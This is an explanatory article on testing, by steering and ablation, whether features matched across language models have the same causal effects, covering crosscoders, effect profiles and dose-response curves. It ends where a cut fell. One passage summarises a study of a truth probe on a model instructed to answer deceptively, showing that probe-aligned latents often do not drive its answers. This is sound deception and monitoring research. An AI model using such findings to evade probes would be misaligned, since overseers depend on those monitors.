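# Testing by steering and ablation whether matched features do the same thing in different models

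## Features, matches and interventions

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers who study these numbers look for features, which are properties of the input or the coming output that the model represents in them. For example, a model might represent that the text is French, that a quotation is still open, or that the name of a month probably comes next. Models trained separately by different teams often seem to contain the same features. A match is the claim that a feature of model A corresponds to a feature of model B.

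Two features are usually matched because they respond to the same passages or occupy corresponding places in their models. It is a stronger claim that they also have the same effect on what each model does next, and these similarities don't establish it. Testing that claim requires changing the features in both models while the models run.

### The residual stream and its features

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one working space. At every token position the model keeps a vector. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it (and from the vectors at earlier positions), and adds the result back in:

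$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{output of layer } l$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, according to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. Later layers get information from earlier ones only through the stream, so it is a natural place to look for features and change them.

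Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in this space. The further the stream vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A model seems to represent many more features than the stream has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and each coordinate carries a little of many features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the crowd apart. It is a small network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. The first equation, the encoder, decides how active latent $i$ is:

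$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + b$$

Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ and penalises activity, so only a few latents are on for any one token. The dictionaries are big. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used 24,576 latents to describe a 768-dimensional stream.

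A latent therefore has two directions, which can differ. The encoder direction $w_i$ determines when the latent is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it writes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) calls them the detection direction and the representation direction.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish latents from features because one feature may split across several latents, or a more specific latent may absorb part of a general one. A match between two latents is therefore indirect evidence about features.

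### Why the coordinates of two models do not line up

Two models' vectors often can't be compared number by number because they have different lengths. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m, a small open research model, and 768 in the larger Pythia-160m. It has 2,048 in Google's Gemma-1-2B and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

Equal widths do not rescue the comparison. Take a model and pick any rotation $R$ of its activation space. Rotate everything that the layers write into the stream, so that it holds $Rh$ wherever it used to hold $h$. Then multiply every weight matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by the inverse rotation. Each layer now computes

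$$(W R^{-1})(R h) = W h,$$

which is what it computed before. The predictions are the same on every input, and yet a feature that lay along $d$ now lies along $Rd$. In a space of hundreds of dimensions a random rotation leaves those two directions almost perpendicular. Training has no strong reason to prefer one of these equivalent arrangements to another, so coordinate 17 of model A and coordinate 17 of model B share a number and little else.

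Trained models depart slightly from this picture. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each dimension separately. These coordinates seem to be of little use for comparing models. *SharedSAE* (2026) paired the raw residual dimensions of different models by best correlation, and the median correlation strength was still only 0.14.

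Separately trained models differ mostly in the basis they use for their representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages and measured how often a representation in one model had its true counterpart as its nearest neighbour in the other. This happened 0.2% of the time in the original coordinates and 88.7% of the time after a single fitted rotation. A forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, fitted such a rotation between independently trained transformers and found that it was about as far from no rotation as a random rotation would be. Two models can therefore closely agree on how their representations are positioned relative to one another, even when their raw vectors look unrelated.

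### How researchers propose a match

The expectation that separately trained networks learn the same features is older than SAEs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces it to two earlier findings. Li and colleagues, in their work on "convergent learning", found neurons that behaved similarly in different networks, and Olah and colleagues found curve detectors recurring across vision models. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea as the universality hypothesis in 2020. Single neurons were poor units for testing it in language models because each one responds to a mixture of things, so researchers turned to SAE latents.

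**Correlated activation.** The most common method runs the same text through both models, records how active each latent is on each token, and looks for pairs that rise and fall together. For latent $i$ of A and latent $j$ of B, with activations $f_i$ and $g_j$, the score is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f_i - \mu_i)(g_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each latent's mean and standard deviation over the text. Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which doesn't use attention. For each Pythia latent, they found the most correlated latent anywhere in Mamba, using a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.681, compared with 0.291 for the same procedure on neurons.

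Searching hundreds of thousands of candidates for the best match inflates the score, so Wang and colleagues also ran a baseline with random latents, whose average stayed below about 0.2. Even two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.806, and two Pythia models with different random seeds reached 0.725. Compared with these ceilings, changing the architecture did not lower the score much. The highest correlations belonged mostly to simple latents, which fire on a single token or a punctuation mark. Latents for more abstract themes tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched latents responded to the same theme but fired most strongly on different examples.

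Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same kind of pairing to compare the feature spaces of different models. They matched each latent in one SAE to its most correlated latent in the other. Then they discarded pairs whose top tokens were spaces, punctuation or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They tested whether the decoder directions of these pairs were arranged similarly in the two models, using measures that ignore rotation. One measure, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of the two sets of directions that vary together across the pairs, and averages their correlations. It gave 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, against 0.009 when the partners were shuffled.

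That large gap applies only to the one-fifth of pairs that passed a filter for shared meaning, not to the two dictionaries as wholes. A second measure, which compares the distances between directions within each model, gave a much weaker 0.195 for the same layers, though this was still far above its shuffled baseline. Lan and colleagues also found that the local and global scores could disagree, with some sets of pairs having a mean activation correlation around 0.6 but an SVCCA score around 0.03. The method needs both models to split text into the same tokens, so they could study only models that share a tokenizer.

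What correlation measures is when two latents fire. The direction that each of them writes does not enter into it.

**Decoder directions.** The second method compares exactly those directions, by the cosine of the angle between them. If both SAEs describe the same model, the cosine can be taken directly. Between separately trained models somebody first has to fit a map $T$ from A's space to B's, and the score becomes

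$$\cos(T d_i^A,\; d_j^B).$$

A researcher must then decide what counts as a match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how deleting most of a model's small weights changes its features, compares three rules, with a cosine of 0.7 as the main threshold. The loosest accepts any latent whose cosine with its best partner is above the threshold. A stricter one requires each latent to be the other's best partner. A third pairs latents greedily, most similar first, and uses each only once. The share of features counted as matched depends on the choice of rule as well as on the models. Between separately trained models, it also depends on the quality of the map $T$, so a low cosine may only mean that $T$ is bad.

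Latents that fire together need not write in the same direction. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation can vary independently, even for SAEs that reconstruct their activations perfectly. Decoder similarity can be 1 while co-activation is 0, or the reverse. The first case can arise when one SAE uses a single latent for a feature and another splits it between a latent for news articles and a latent for fiction. Those two halves may write an identical direction but never be active on the same token.

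**Paired decoders.** A crosscoder avoids the search for partners by learning one dictionary for both models at once. It reads the activations $h^A$ and $h^B$ that the two models produce on the same text, and computes a single activation for each latent:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^A \cdot h^A + w_i^B \cdot h^B + b_i)$$

It then rebuilds each model's vector separately, with a decoder direction for each:

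$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

The directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ may have different lengths and live in spaces of different widths. The match comes built in, since both belong to latent $i$. What remains open is whether latent $i$ is really used for both models, and for this researchers look at the relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, write it as

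$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

A latent with a value near 1 contributes almost only to A's reconstruction, one near 0 almost only to B's, and one near 0.5 about equally to both. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from, the latents fell into three clear clusters on this measure. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and the rest were shared.

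The "shared" label deserves some suspicion, because the training objective rewards a latent for helping to reconstruct both models' activations, so an ordinary crosscoder leans towards sharing. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of only about 0.89. They address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing the other model's decoder at zero there. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that model-exclusive latents are hard to interpret because they tend to fire often and on a mixture of unrelated things.

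In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models trained separately from scratch. They found many latents that were classed as shared by the norm even though their two decoder directions had a cosine near zero. They conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ a lot. This may well be true, but the near-zero cosines are weak evidence for it. Two models trained from scratch have no common basis, so by the rotation argument above, even a perfectly shared feature would be expected to give a cosine near zero. The raw cosine is much more informative for a model and its own fine-tuned version, because they start from the same weights.

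### Three ways to intervene

All the methods above observe the models without disturbing them. An intervention changes the stream at a chosen layer, and the rest of the model then runs on the altered vector. Below, $h$ is the stream vector before the change and the arrow means "replace with".

**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ is the dose. Steering can be applied to any text, including text where the feature was absent, so it shows the effect of the feature's direction where the model would not have produced it.

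**Ablation** removes a feature's contribution. For an SAE latent the basic form subtracts whatever the latent was writing:

$$h \leftarrow h - f_i(h)\, d_i$$

The basic formula changes nothing where the latent is off. A common variant replaces the latent's actual contribution with its average, so that the model does not receive an unusually empty vector. Another projects out the direction $d_i$, which removes everything along it, including anything other latents contributed. This removes more than the basic formula does, and the two can give different results for the same latent.

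**An interchange intervention** replaces part of one run's activations with the corresponding part from another run. If $h'$ is the vector from the donor run and $P$ is the projection onto the direction or subspace of interest, then

$$h \leftarrow h + P(h' - h).$$

Everything outside the subspace stays the same. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example within single models. It replaces a component of the last token's hidden state with the same component from a donor text, then measures how much the next-token probabilities change, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The probabilities hardly changed when the donor was a paraphrase, but changed a great deal when it had a different meaning. If the donor run belongs to another model, $h'$ first needs translating into the receiving model's coordinates.

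Steering and ablation test different things about a feature. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) defines three terms for its own setting, where features found in a high-resource language should help the model reason in a low-resource one. A set of features is sufficient if activating its direction improves reasoning in the low-resource language, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in the high-resource language, and specific if random or excluded features do not produce the same effect. These operational definitions are much weaker than logical sufficiency and necessity. The paper limits its causal claims to interventions within one fixed, trained model.

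Resemblance between two features does not establish that they do the same thing in their respective models. In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, Lindsey and colleagues found that the paired decoder directions of shared latents were highly aligned in almost all cases. They took this to suggest that the latents represent the same concept and perform the same function in both models. For a few thousand others, the correlation was very low or even negative, and they suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Both readings are plausible. But a direction's effect on the output depends on the later layers that read it, and correlated activations, aligned decoders and crosscoder pairings can all be found without examining those layers. Suvorikova and colleagues accordingly treat similarity of effect as separate from similarity of activation and of decoder direction.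 Any proposed match therefore still needs a test of whether the same intervention on both features changes the two models' outputs in the same way.

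## What it means for two features to do the same thing

Researchers can often compare two models' outputs directly, even though the models' activation vectors have no common coordinates. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. If two models share a vocabulary, the logit for "Paris" refers to the same prediction in both, so researchers can compare the two logits without first fitting a map between the models. If the vocabularies differ, researchers can use only words that are single tokens in both models, or measure a behaviour, such as how often each model refuses a request.

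A researcher can therefore test a match by comparing how the two interventions change the logits. These changes can agree in several ways, some much stricter than others.

### Measuring an effect

Let $F_A$ stand for everything model A computes between the chosen layer and the logits. Steering along $d^A$ with dose $\alpha$ on a text $x$ changes the logits by

$$e^A(x) = F_A(h^A(x) + \alpha d^A) - F_A(h^A(x)).$$

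Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the average change has to be subtracted before effects are compared, which gives the change in centred logits. Skipping this step can badly distort a comparison. For instance, the changes (6, 5, 4) and (1, 0, −1) have identical effects on the probabilities, but the cosine between them is only 0.16.

The effect profile $E^A$ is the list of these centred changes for a whole set of prompts, laid end to end as one long vector. Two numbers then compare B's profile with A's:

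$$\cos(E^A, E^B) = \frac{E^A \cdot E^B}{\|E^A\|\,\|E^B\|}, \qquad c = \frac{E^A \cdot E^B}{\|E^A\|^2}.$$

The cosine measures how closely the two patterns match, regardless of their strength. The scale $c$ is the factor that brings A's profile closest to B's. Suvorikova and colleagues use essentially the same cosine, but with ablation instead of steering and without centring, and call it causal similarity. They define it for two latents at the same location in one model, but the formula uses only outputs, so it works equally well for two models with the same vocabulary.

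### Grades of equivalence

The weakest claim is that both interventions change some chosen quantity in the same direction. For example, steering either feature might make "yes" more likely. A feature with an unrelated effect has roughly an even chance of matching the direction, so agreement on one such quantity is very weak evidence that the two features do the same thing.

A better claim is that the two features have the same effect profile up to scale, meaning a cosine near 1 and a positive $c$. This claim covers every token and prompt in the test. It allows the strengths of the effects to differ, because a unit of steering in one model has no natural counterpart in another.

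Both of these comparisons use a single dose. A dose-response curve records the effect over a range of doses, including where it levels off and where the text becomes incoherent. Two features have the same curve if there is one constant $k$ such that a dose of $k\alpha$ in B has the same effect as $\alpha$ in A throughout the range. The constant can be far from 1. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual stream vector at the layers they steered, and found about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, 772 in Gemma-2-2B-it and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A dose of 10 was the top of their range for Llama and would have almost no effect in Qwen.

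Ablation tests whether two features are equally necessary for a behaviour, meaning that removing each one damages the behaviour to the same extent in its own model. This doesn't follow from matching dose-response curves, because B may have other features that can do the same job. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that for hypernymy, the relation between "dog" and the broader term "animal", inserting the relevant SAE latents had a strong effect but removing them had a weak one. The paper attributes this to many latents encoding the relation redundantly. It measured the effects on the predictions of a separate classifier that reads the model's activations, so they may not carry over to what the model writes.

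The most demanding claim is interchangeability. The feature's state in A, once translated, can stand in for its state in B, and B's later layers then produce the corresponding output. Let $T$ translate A's activations into B's space and $S$ translate A's outputs into B's (with a shared vocabulary, $S$ changes nothing). The claim is that this diagram commutes, which means that both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same result:

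$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
h^A & \xrightarrow{\ \text{intervene, then run A}\ } & \text{output of A} \\
\Big\downarrow {\scriptstyle T} & & \Big\downarrow {\scriptstyle S} \\
T(h^A) & \xrightarrow{\ \text{intervene, then run B}\ } & \text{output of B}
\end{array}
$$

For steering, the equation is

$$S\big(F_A(h^A + \alpha d^A)\big) = F_B\big(T(h^A) + k\alpha\, d^B\big).$$

For two features to be interchangeable, intervening in model A and then translating the result to model B must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening in B. This must hold for every intervention on the feature, including removing it or giving it the value it had on another text.

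The right-hand side of the diagram has to be the output, or at least a layer after the intervention. If we stopped at the layer of the intervention, with a linear $T$ and $d^B = T d^A$, then $T(h^A + \alpha d^A) = T h^A + \alpha T d^A$ would hold for any direction, including a random one. The diagram would commute by algebra, without running any part of B.

The equation also requires the two models to agree at a dose of zero, when there is no intervention. Real models seldom agree exactly, so a practical test compares the changes in output along the two routes and reports how close they are. The idea comes from causal abstraction, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as a framework for defining notions of equivalence between two causal models. These are usually a network and an algorithm it might implement, but here both are networks.

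### A toy example

Suppose that models B, C and D each have a feature that is active on exactly the same texts as model A's feature, and to the same degree, so each feature's activation correlation with A's is 1. For simplicity, there is one prompt, and the vocabulary contains only "yes", "maybe" and "no". Steering A's feature changes the centred logits of these tokens by (1, 0, −1), which favours "yes" over "no".

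| Model | Change in (yes, maybe, no) | Activation correlation with A | Cosine with A's effect | Scale $c$ | Size relative to A's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| D | (1, −2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |

The dot product of B's effect with A's is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0 + (-1) \times (-0.5) = 1$. The two vectors have lengths $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{0.5}$, whose product is also 1, so the cosine is 1. Dividing the dot product by $\|E^A\|^2 = 2$ gives a scale of 0.5. B's feature therefore has the same effect profile as A's at half the strength. If effects grow in proportion to the dose, doubling the dose in B would reproduce A's effect exactly.

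C's feature does nothing, so its profile has no direction and the cosine is undefined. Two inert features would need separate treatment for the same reason. D's feature has a large effect, but the dot product is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so none of that effect lies along A's profile. If all three tokens start out equally likely, A's intervention takes "yes" to 67% and "no" to 9%, while B's takes them to 51% and 19%. D's takes both to 49% and almost eliminates "maybe", without favouring either answer.

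A researcher who recorded only the logit for "yes" would reach the opposite conclusion, because D raises that logit by 1, as A does, while B raises it by only 0.5.

### Why activation leaves the effect open

The toy numbers may look contrived, but nothing in the way features act rules them out. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a result that isolates the missing ingredient. Suppose the layers after the intervention respond to small changes like a fixed matrix $J$. Ablating latent $i$ then changes the logits by $-f_i J d_i$, and the causal similarity of two latents splits into a product. They prove this for one model, but the same algebra goes through if each model has its own matrix:

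$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho \cdot \cos(J_A d^A,\; J_B d^B), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f g]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}}.$$

The first factor, $\rho$, measures how much the two latents are active together. Matching by activation estimates this quantity, except that a Pearson correlation also subtracts the averages. The second factor depends on what the later layers do with each direction, so it cannot be estimated from activation data. In the toy example, $\rho$ is 1 in every case, and the second factor is 1 for B, undefined for C and 0 for D.

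Since a cosine is at most 1, co-activation only sets an upper limit on how similar the effects of ablation can be. Under steering, co-activation doesn't affect the comparison, because the researcher adds the direction whether or not the latent is active. Comparing decoder directions doesn't establish how similar their effects are either. Suvorikova and colleagues show that two perpendicular directions can have identical effects if $J$ maps them to the same vector.

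*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whole networks. It analyses deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications simple enough to solve exactly. In these networks, the hidden activations and the function computed can vary separately, so linear regression may predict one network's activations very well from another's even though the two networks compute different functions.

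The studies below can only partly show how often this happens in real language models, because each examines features within single models. They show that a latent's activations often fail to predict its effects even within the same model, where a poor map between models can't be the cause. They don't show that matched features in two models have different effects, and models trained on similar text quite possibly share effects as well as activations.

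### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it produces. To measure either role, they first guess what a latent stands for using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the latent's decoder direction, skipping the layers in between. The 20 tokens with the highest scores make up the latent's list, $\ell$.

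The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens, $T$, that are on this list:

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they amplify the latent strongly while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then take whichever token on the list ranks highest among the model's predictions, and weight its probability $p$ by its rank $r$ in the vocabulary $V$. The score is the increase that the intervention causes:

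$$S_{out} = \Big(1 - \frac{r'}{|V|}\Big)p' - \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p,$$

with primes marking the values after the intervention.

Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In roughly the last third, the pattern reversed. Very few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was about 0.000005. Another, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

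A latent with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. At a high steering strength, the "primary" latent made the model write "school", which wasn't on the latent's token list, over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary".

Choosing latents by output score made steering work better. Without selection, the generated texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens each. Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the same list of tokens is used both to select latents and to measure success.

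AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered text on whether it expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, is a more independent check. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores, but part of that improvement appeared in their own rerun without selection. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the published score was 0.191, the rerun scored 0.293 without selection, and selection raised it to 0.546. At layer 31, the published score was 0.140, and the rerun scored 0.387 without selection and 0.470 with it. Selection by itself therefore still improved the score, by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

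This could be a problem for matching features between models. The single-token and punctuation latents with the highest activation correlations in Wang and colleagues' work look like input features. If they are, the matches best supported by activations may have the least effect on the output. Nobody seems to have checked this directly, but the possibility is a good reason to measure output scores for both features in a match before interpreting a weak steering result.

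### Information that a model carries but does not use

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents behind such a probe also drive the model's answers. They used an existing truth probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively.

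They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE once by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in each latent would shift the answer. The top 100 of the two rankings had 12 latents in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the latents best aligned with the probe are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

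Then they ablated equal-sized sets of latents. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The probe's reading shifted more when they removed the probe-only latents (a relative 0.24) than when they removed the shared ones (0.05). The model's answers stayed well-formed throughout.

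Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared set partly by how sensitive the answer was to each latent, and they then measured that same answer, which might have given the set an unfair advantage. That criterion alone doesn't explain the result, because the 16 latents with the highest gradients reversed only 5.4% of answers. When they ranked the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. These results all come from one model, one layer and one task.

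Relying on geometry alone failed here, but activation data was still useful. A set of 16 latents selected by combining alignment with how strongly each latent fires reversed 17.6% of answers, more than the shared set of the same size. Matching latents between models by aligned directions risks a similar failure, because it may pair a latent that B uses with one in A that only carries the same information.

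Finding a feature repeatedly doesn't guarantee that it has the expected effect either. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched for translation features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 under four settings each. In each model, 22 latents turned up in all four settings, but only one of the 22 had the expected effect: amplifying it pushed the model towards switching language, and ablating it pushed the model away from switching by a comparable amount. The other 21 had passed the same filter on their activations, but their effects were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction.

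### Effects that change with the prompt

The factorisation above assumed that the later layers act like one fixed matrix. In a real transformer their response depends on the rest of the text, so the same latent can do different things on different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much this matters in Gemma-2-2B, after layer 12. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in logits each time. The simplest measure of consistency is the average cosine between the changes, over all pairs of $n$ contexts:

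$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos\big(e(x_i),\, e(x_k)\big).$$

If this is high, the latent pushes the output in one constant direction, as one would hope when steering with a fixed vector. Further tests check for looser patterns, such as effects that stay within a few directions.

The study compared two populations of latents, drawn from three kinds of SAE. Value-like latents are tied to stable facts, in this case which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data to analyse, 25 had effects in one constant direction. About a fifth showed some other low-dimensional structure, and more than half fitted none of the patterns. Pointer-like latents support operations on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. Of 239 selections of pointer-like latents, three had effects in one constant direction.

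Such latents can still matter a great deal. In one task, the model had to give the label that its prompt attached to certain trigger words. Ablating nine pointer-like latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The latents' effects vary with the correct output, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits.

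Hoang and colleagues caution that the results cover one model and one layer, and that the latents came from a few structured tasks. The exact proportions also depend on thresholds that they describe as reporting conventions. But constant directions are so rare in their data that moderately different thresholds would probably not make them common.

Two features can have the same effect even if that effect varies from prompt to prompt, so an effect profile for comparing models concatenates the logit changes from each prompt instead of averaging them. Suppose a copying feature in model A changes the logits for "apple" and "car" by (1, −1) on one prompt and by (−1, 1) on another. These changes average to zero. A feature in model B that makes the same changes also averages to zero, but so does one that makes the opposite changes on both prompts. When the changes are concatenated, the first feature's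 profile has a cosine of 1 with A's profile, and the second's has a cosine of −1.

### Effects that change with the dose

Researchers commonly label a latent from the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering at one typical dose. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a range of doses. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct had a label related to AI self-disclaimers, such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. If the label were right, a positive dose should have kept that rate high. Instead, the rate fell to 34.4% at +500, where the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and to zero at +1,000. Negative doses also lowered it, to 3.1% at −1,000.

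They call this a mode switch if the text stays coherent at the turning point, and in Qwen it mostly did not. A standard detector of loops and truncated text flagged none of the answers at +500, but only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Gemma-2-2B-it was a much cleaner case. A dose of −200 on a similarly labelled latent cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as coherent as normal by every automatic measure they used.

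It is hard to know how common this is, and they give no estimate. They examined two more Qwen latents closely. One responded steadily to the dose, apart from a slight fall at the top of the dose range, and the other seemed to switch only because its text had broken down. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no other switches, which they attribute to Qwen's text degrading at the doses needed to change its style.

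Comparing two matched latents at a single dose can mislead. They might have similar effects at a low dose but differ at a higher one. At a very high dose, they may seem to have similar effects only because both models have started repeating themselves. A dose-response comparison therefore needs a measure of coherence at every dose, and a loop detector is not sufficient.

In the same study, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that latents can matter together even when the model can do without any one of them. Pushing down any one of three Qwen latents with nearly perpendicular decoder directions, at a dose of −500, left answers to unrelated requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. Pushing down all three together produced text with the outline of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none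 of 360 for five other sets of three latents at the same strength. The evidence is weaker that the combination caused this, rather than the larger total push. Pushing down a single latent hard enough to distort the residual stream by the same amount produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Llama, single and joint suppression did similar damage when the overall distortion was the same.

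If the combination does matter, a one-to-one match can fail a necessity test for a reason largely unrelated to the features' effects. Model A might use a single latent for a function that model B splits across three. Ablating A's latent would then damage the behaviour, while ablating any one of B's would leave it intact.

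## Steering each model with its own half of the match

The most direct way to test a match is to steer each model with its own feature. The researcher adds A's direction to model A's activations and B's direction to model B's, then compares how the two outputs change. This needs no map between the activation spaces, so a poor map can't explain a difference in the effects. But it is hard to steer both models with comparable strength and to measure the effects in a way that means the same thing for both.

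### The procedure

Suppose someone has matched a latent of model A with a latent of model B. The test then has six steps:

1. Take the two native directions, $d^A$ and $d^B$. For SAE latents these are the decoder directions.
2. Choose a layer and a set of token positions in each model.
3. Run both models on the same prompts without intervening, and record the logits, or how often the concept appears in generated text.
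4. Run them again with the directions added, at several doses.
5. Subtract the unsteered results from the steered ones to get the effect profiles $E^A$ and $E^B$.
6. Calculate the cosine and the scale $c$, and compare them with the values that control directions give.

The choice of direction, layer, positions or prompts can decide the result on its own. Much of the evidence comes from Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). They steered three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, towards truthful answers and towards positive sentiment. Their main direction in each model was the mean difference, which for truthfulness is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. They measured its effect on truthfulness as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false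 answer.

When side effects were held equal, steering along the direction that best separated true answers from false ones had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference. A researcher who matches two probes and steers along them may therefore underestimate the effects both features can have.

The layer can matter even more. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated their measurements at ten depths, the effect of Gemma's truthfulness direction fell from 0.56 at layer 21 to 0.05 at layer 27 (of 48), although the activations separated true from false answers about equally well at both layers. Using the same relative depth in every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The effects in Qwen and Gemma were nearly equal at 44% of the depth (0.60 and 0.56) but not at 56% (0.29 and 0.05). A latent belongs to the layer its SAE describes, so a researcher can't move it to a better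 one. They can check whether an intervention known to work in that model still works at that layer.

The effect of steering can depend on which token positions it covers. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) looked for features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B-IT's default assistant from the characters it plays. Steering with several latents at layer 9 made the model drop its character and comment on the task as an AI assistant. In longer conversations, this happened only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message, so steering only the model's own replies would have shown no effect.

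The size of the steering effect also depends on the prompts. Sadeghi and Becker began their truthfulness prompts with an instruction to interpret each question literally. When they removed it, re-estimated the directions and slightly changed the format, the effect fell from 0.60 to 0.51 in Qwen and from 0.56 to 0.19 in Gemma. Gemma's direction had looked about as strong as Qwen's, but after these changes it looked little more than a third as strong. A comparison between models should therefore include several kinds of prompt.

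### Why equal coefficients are not equal doses

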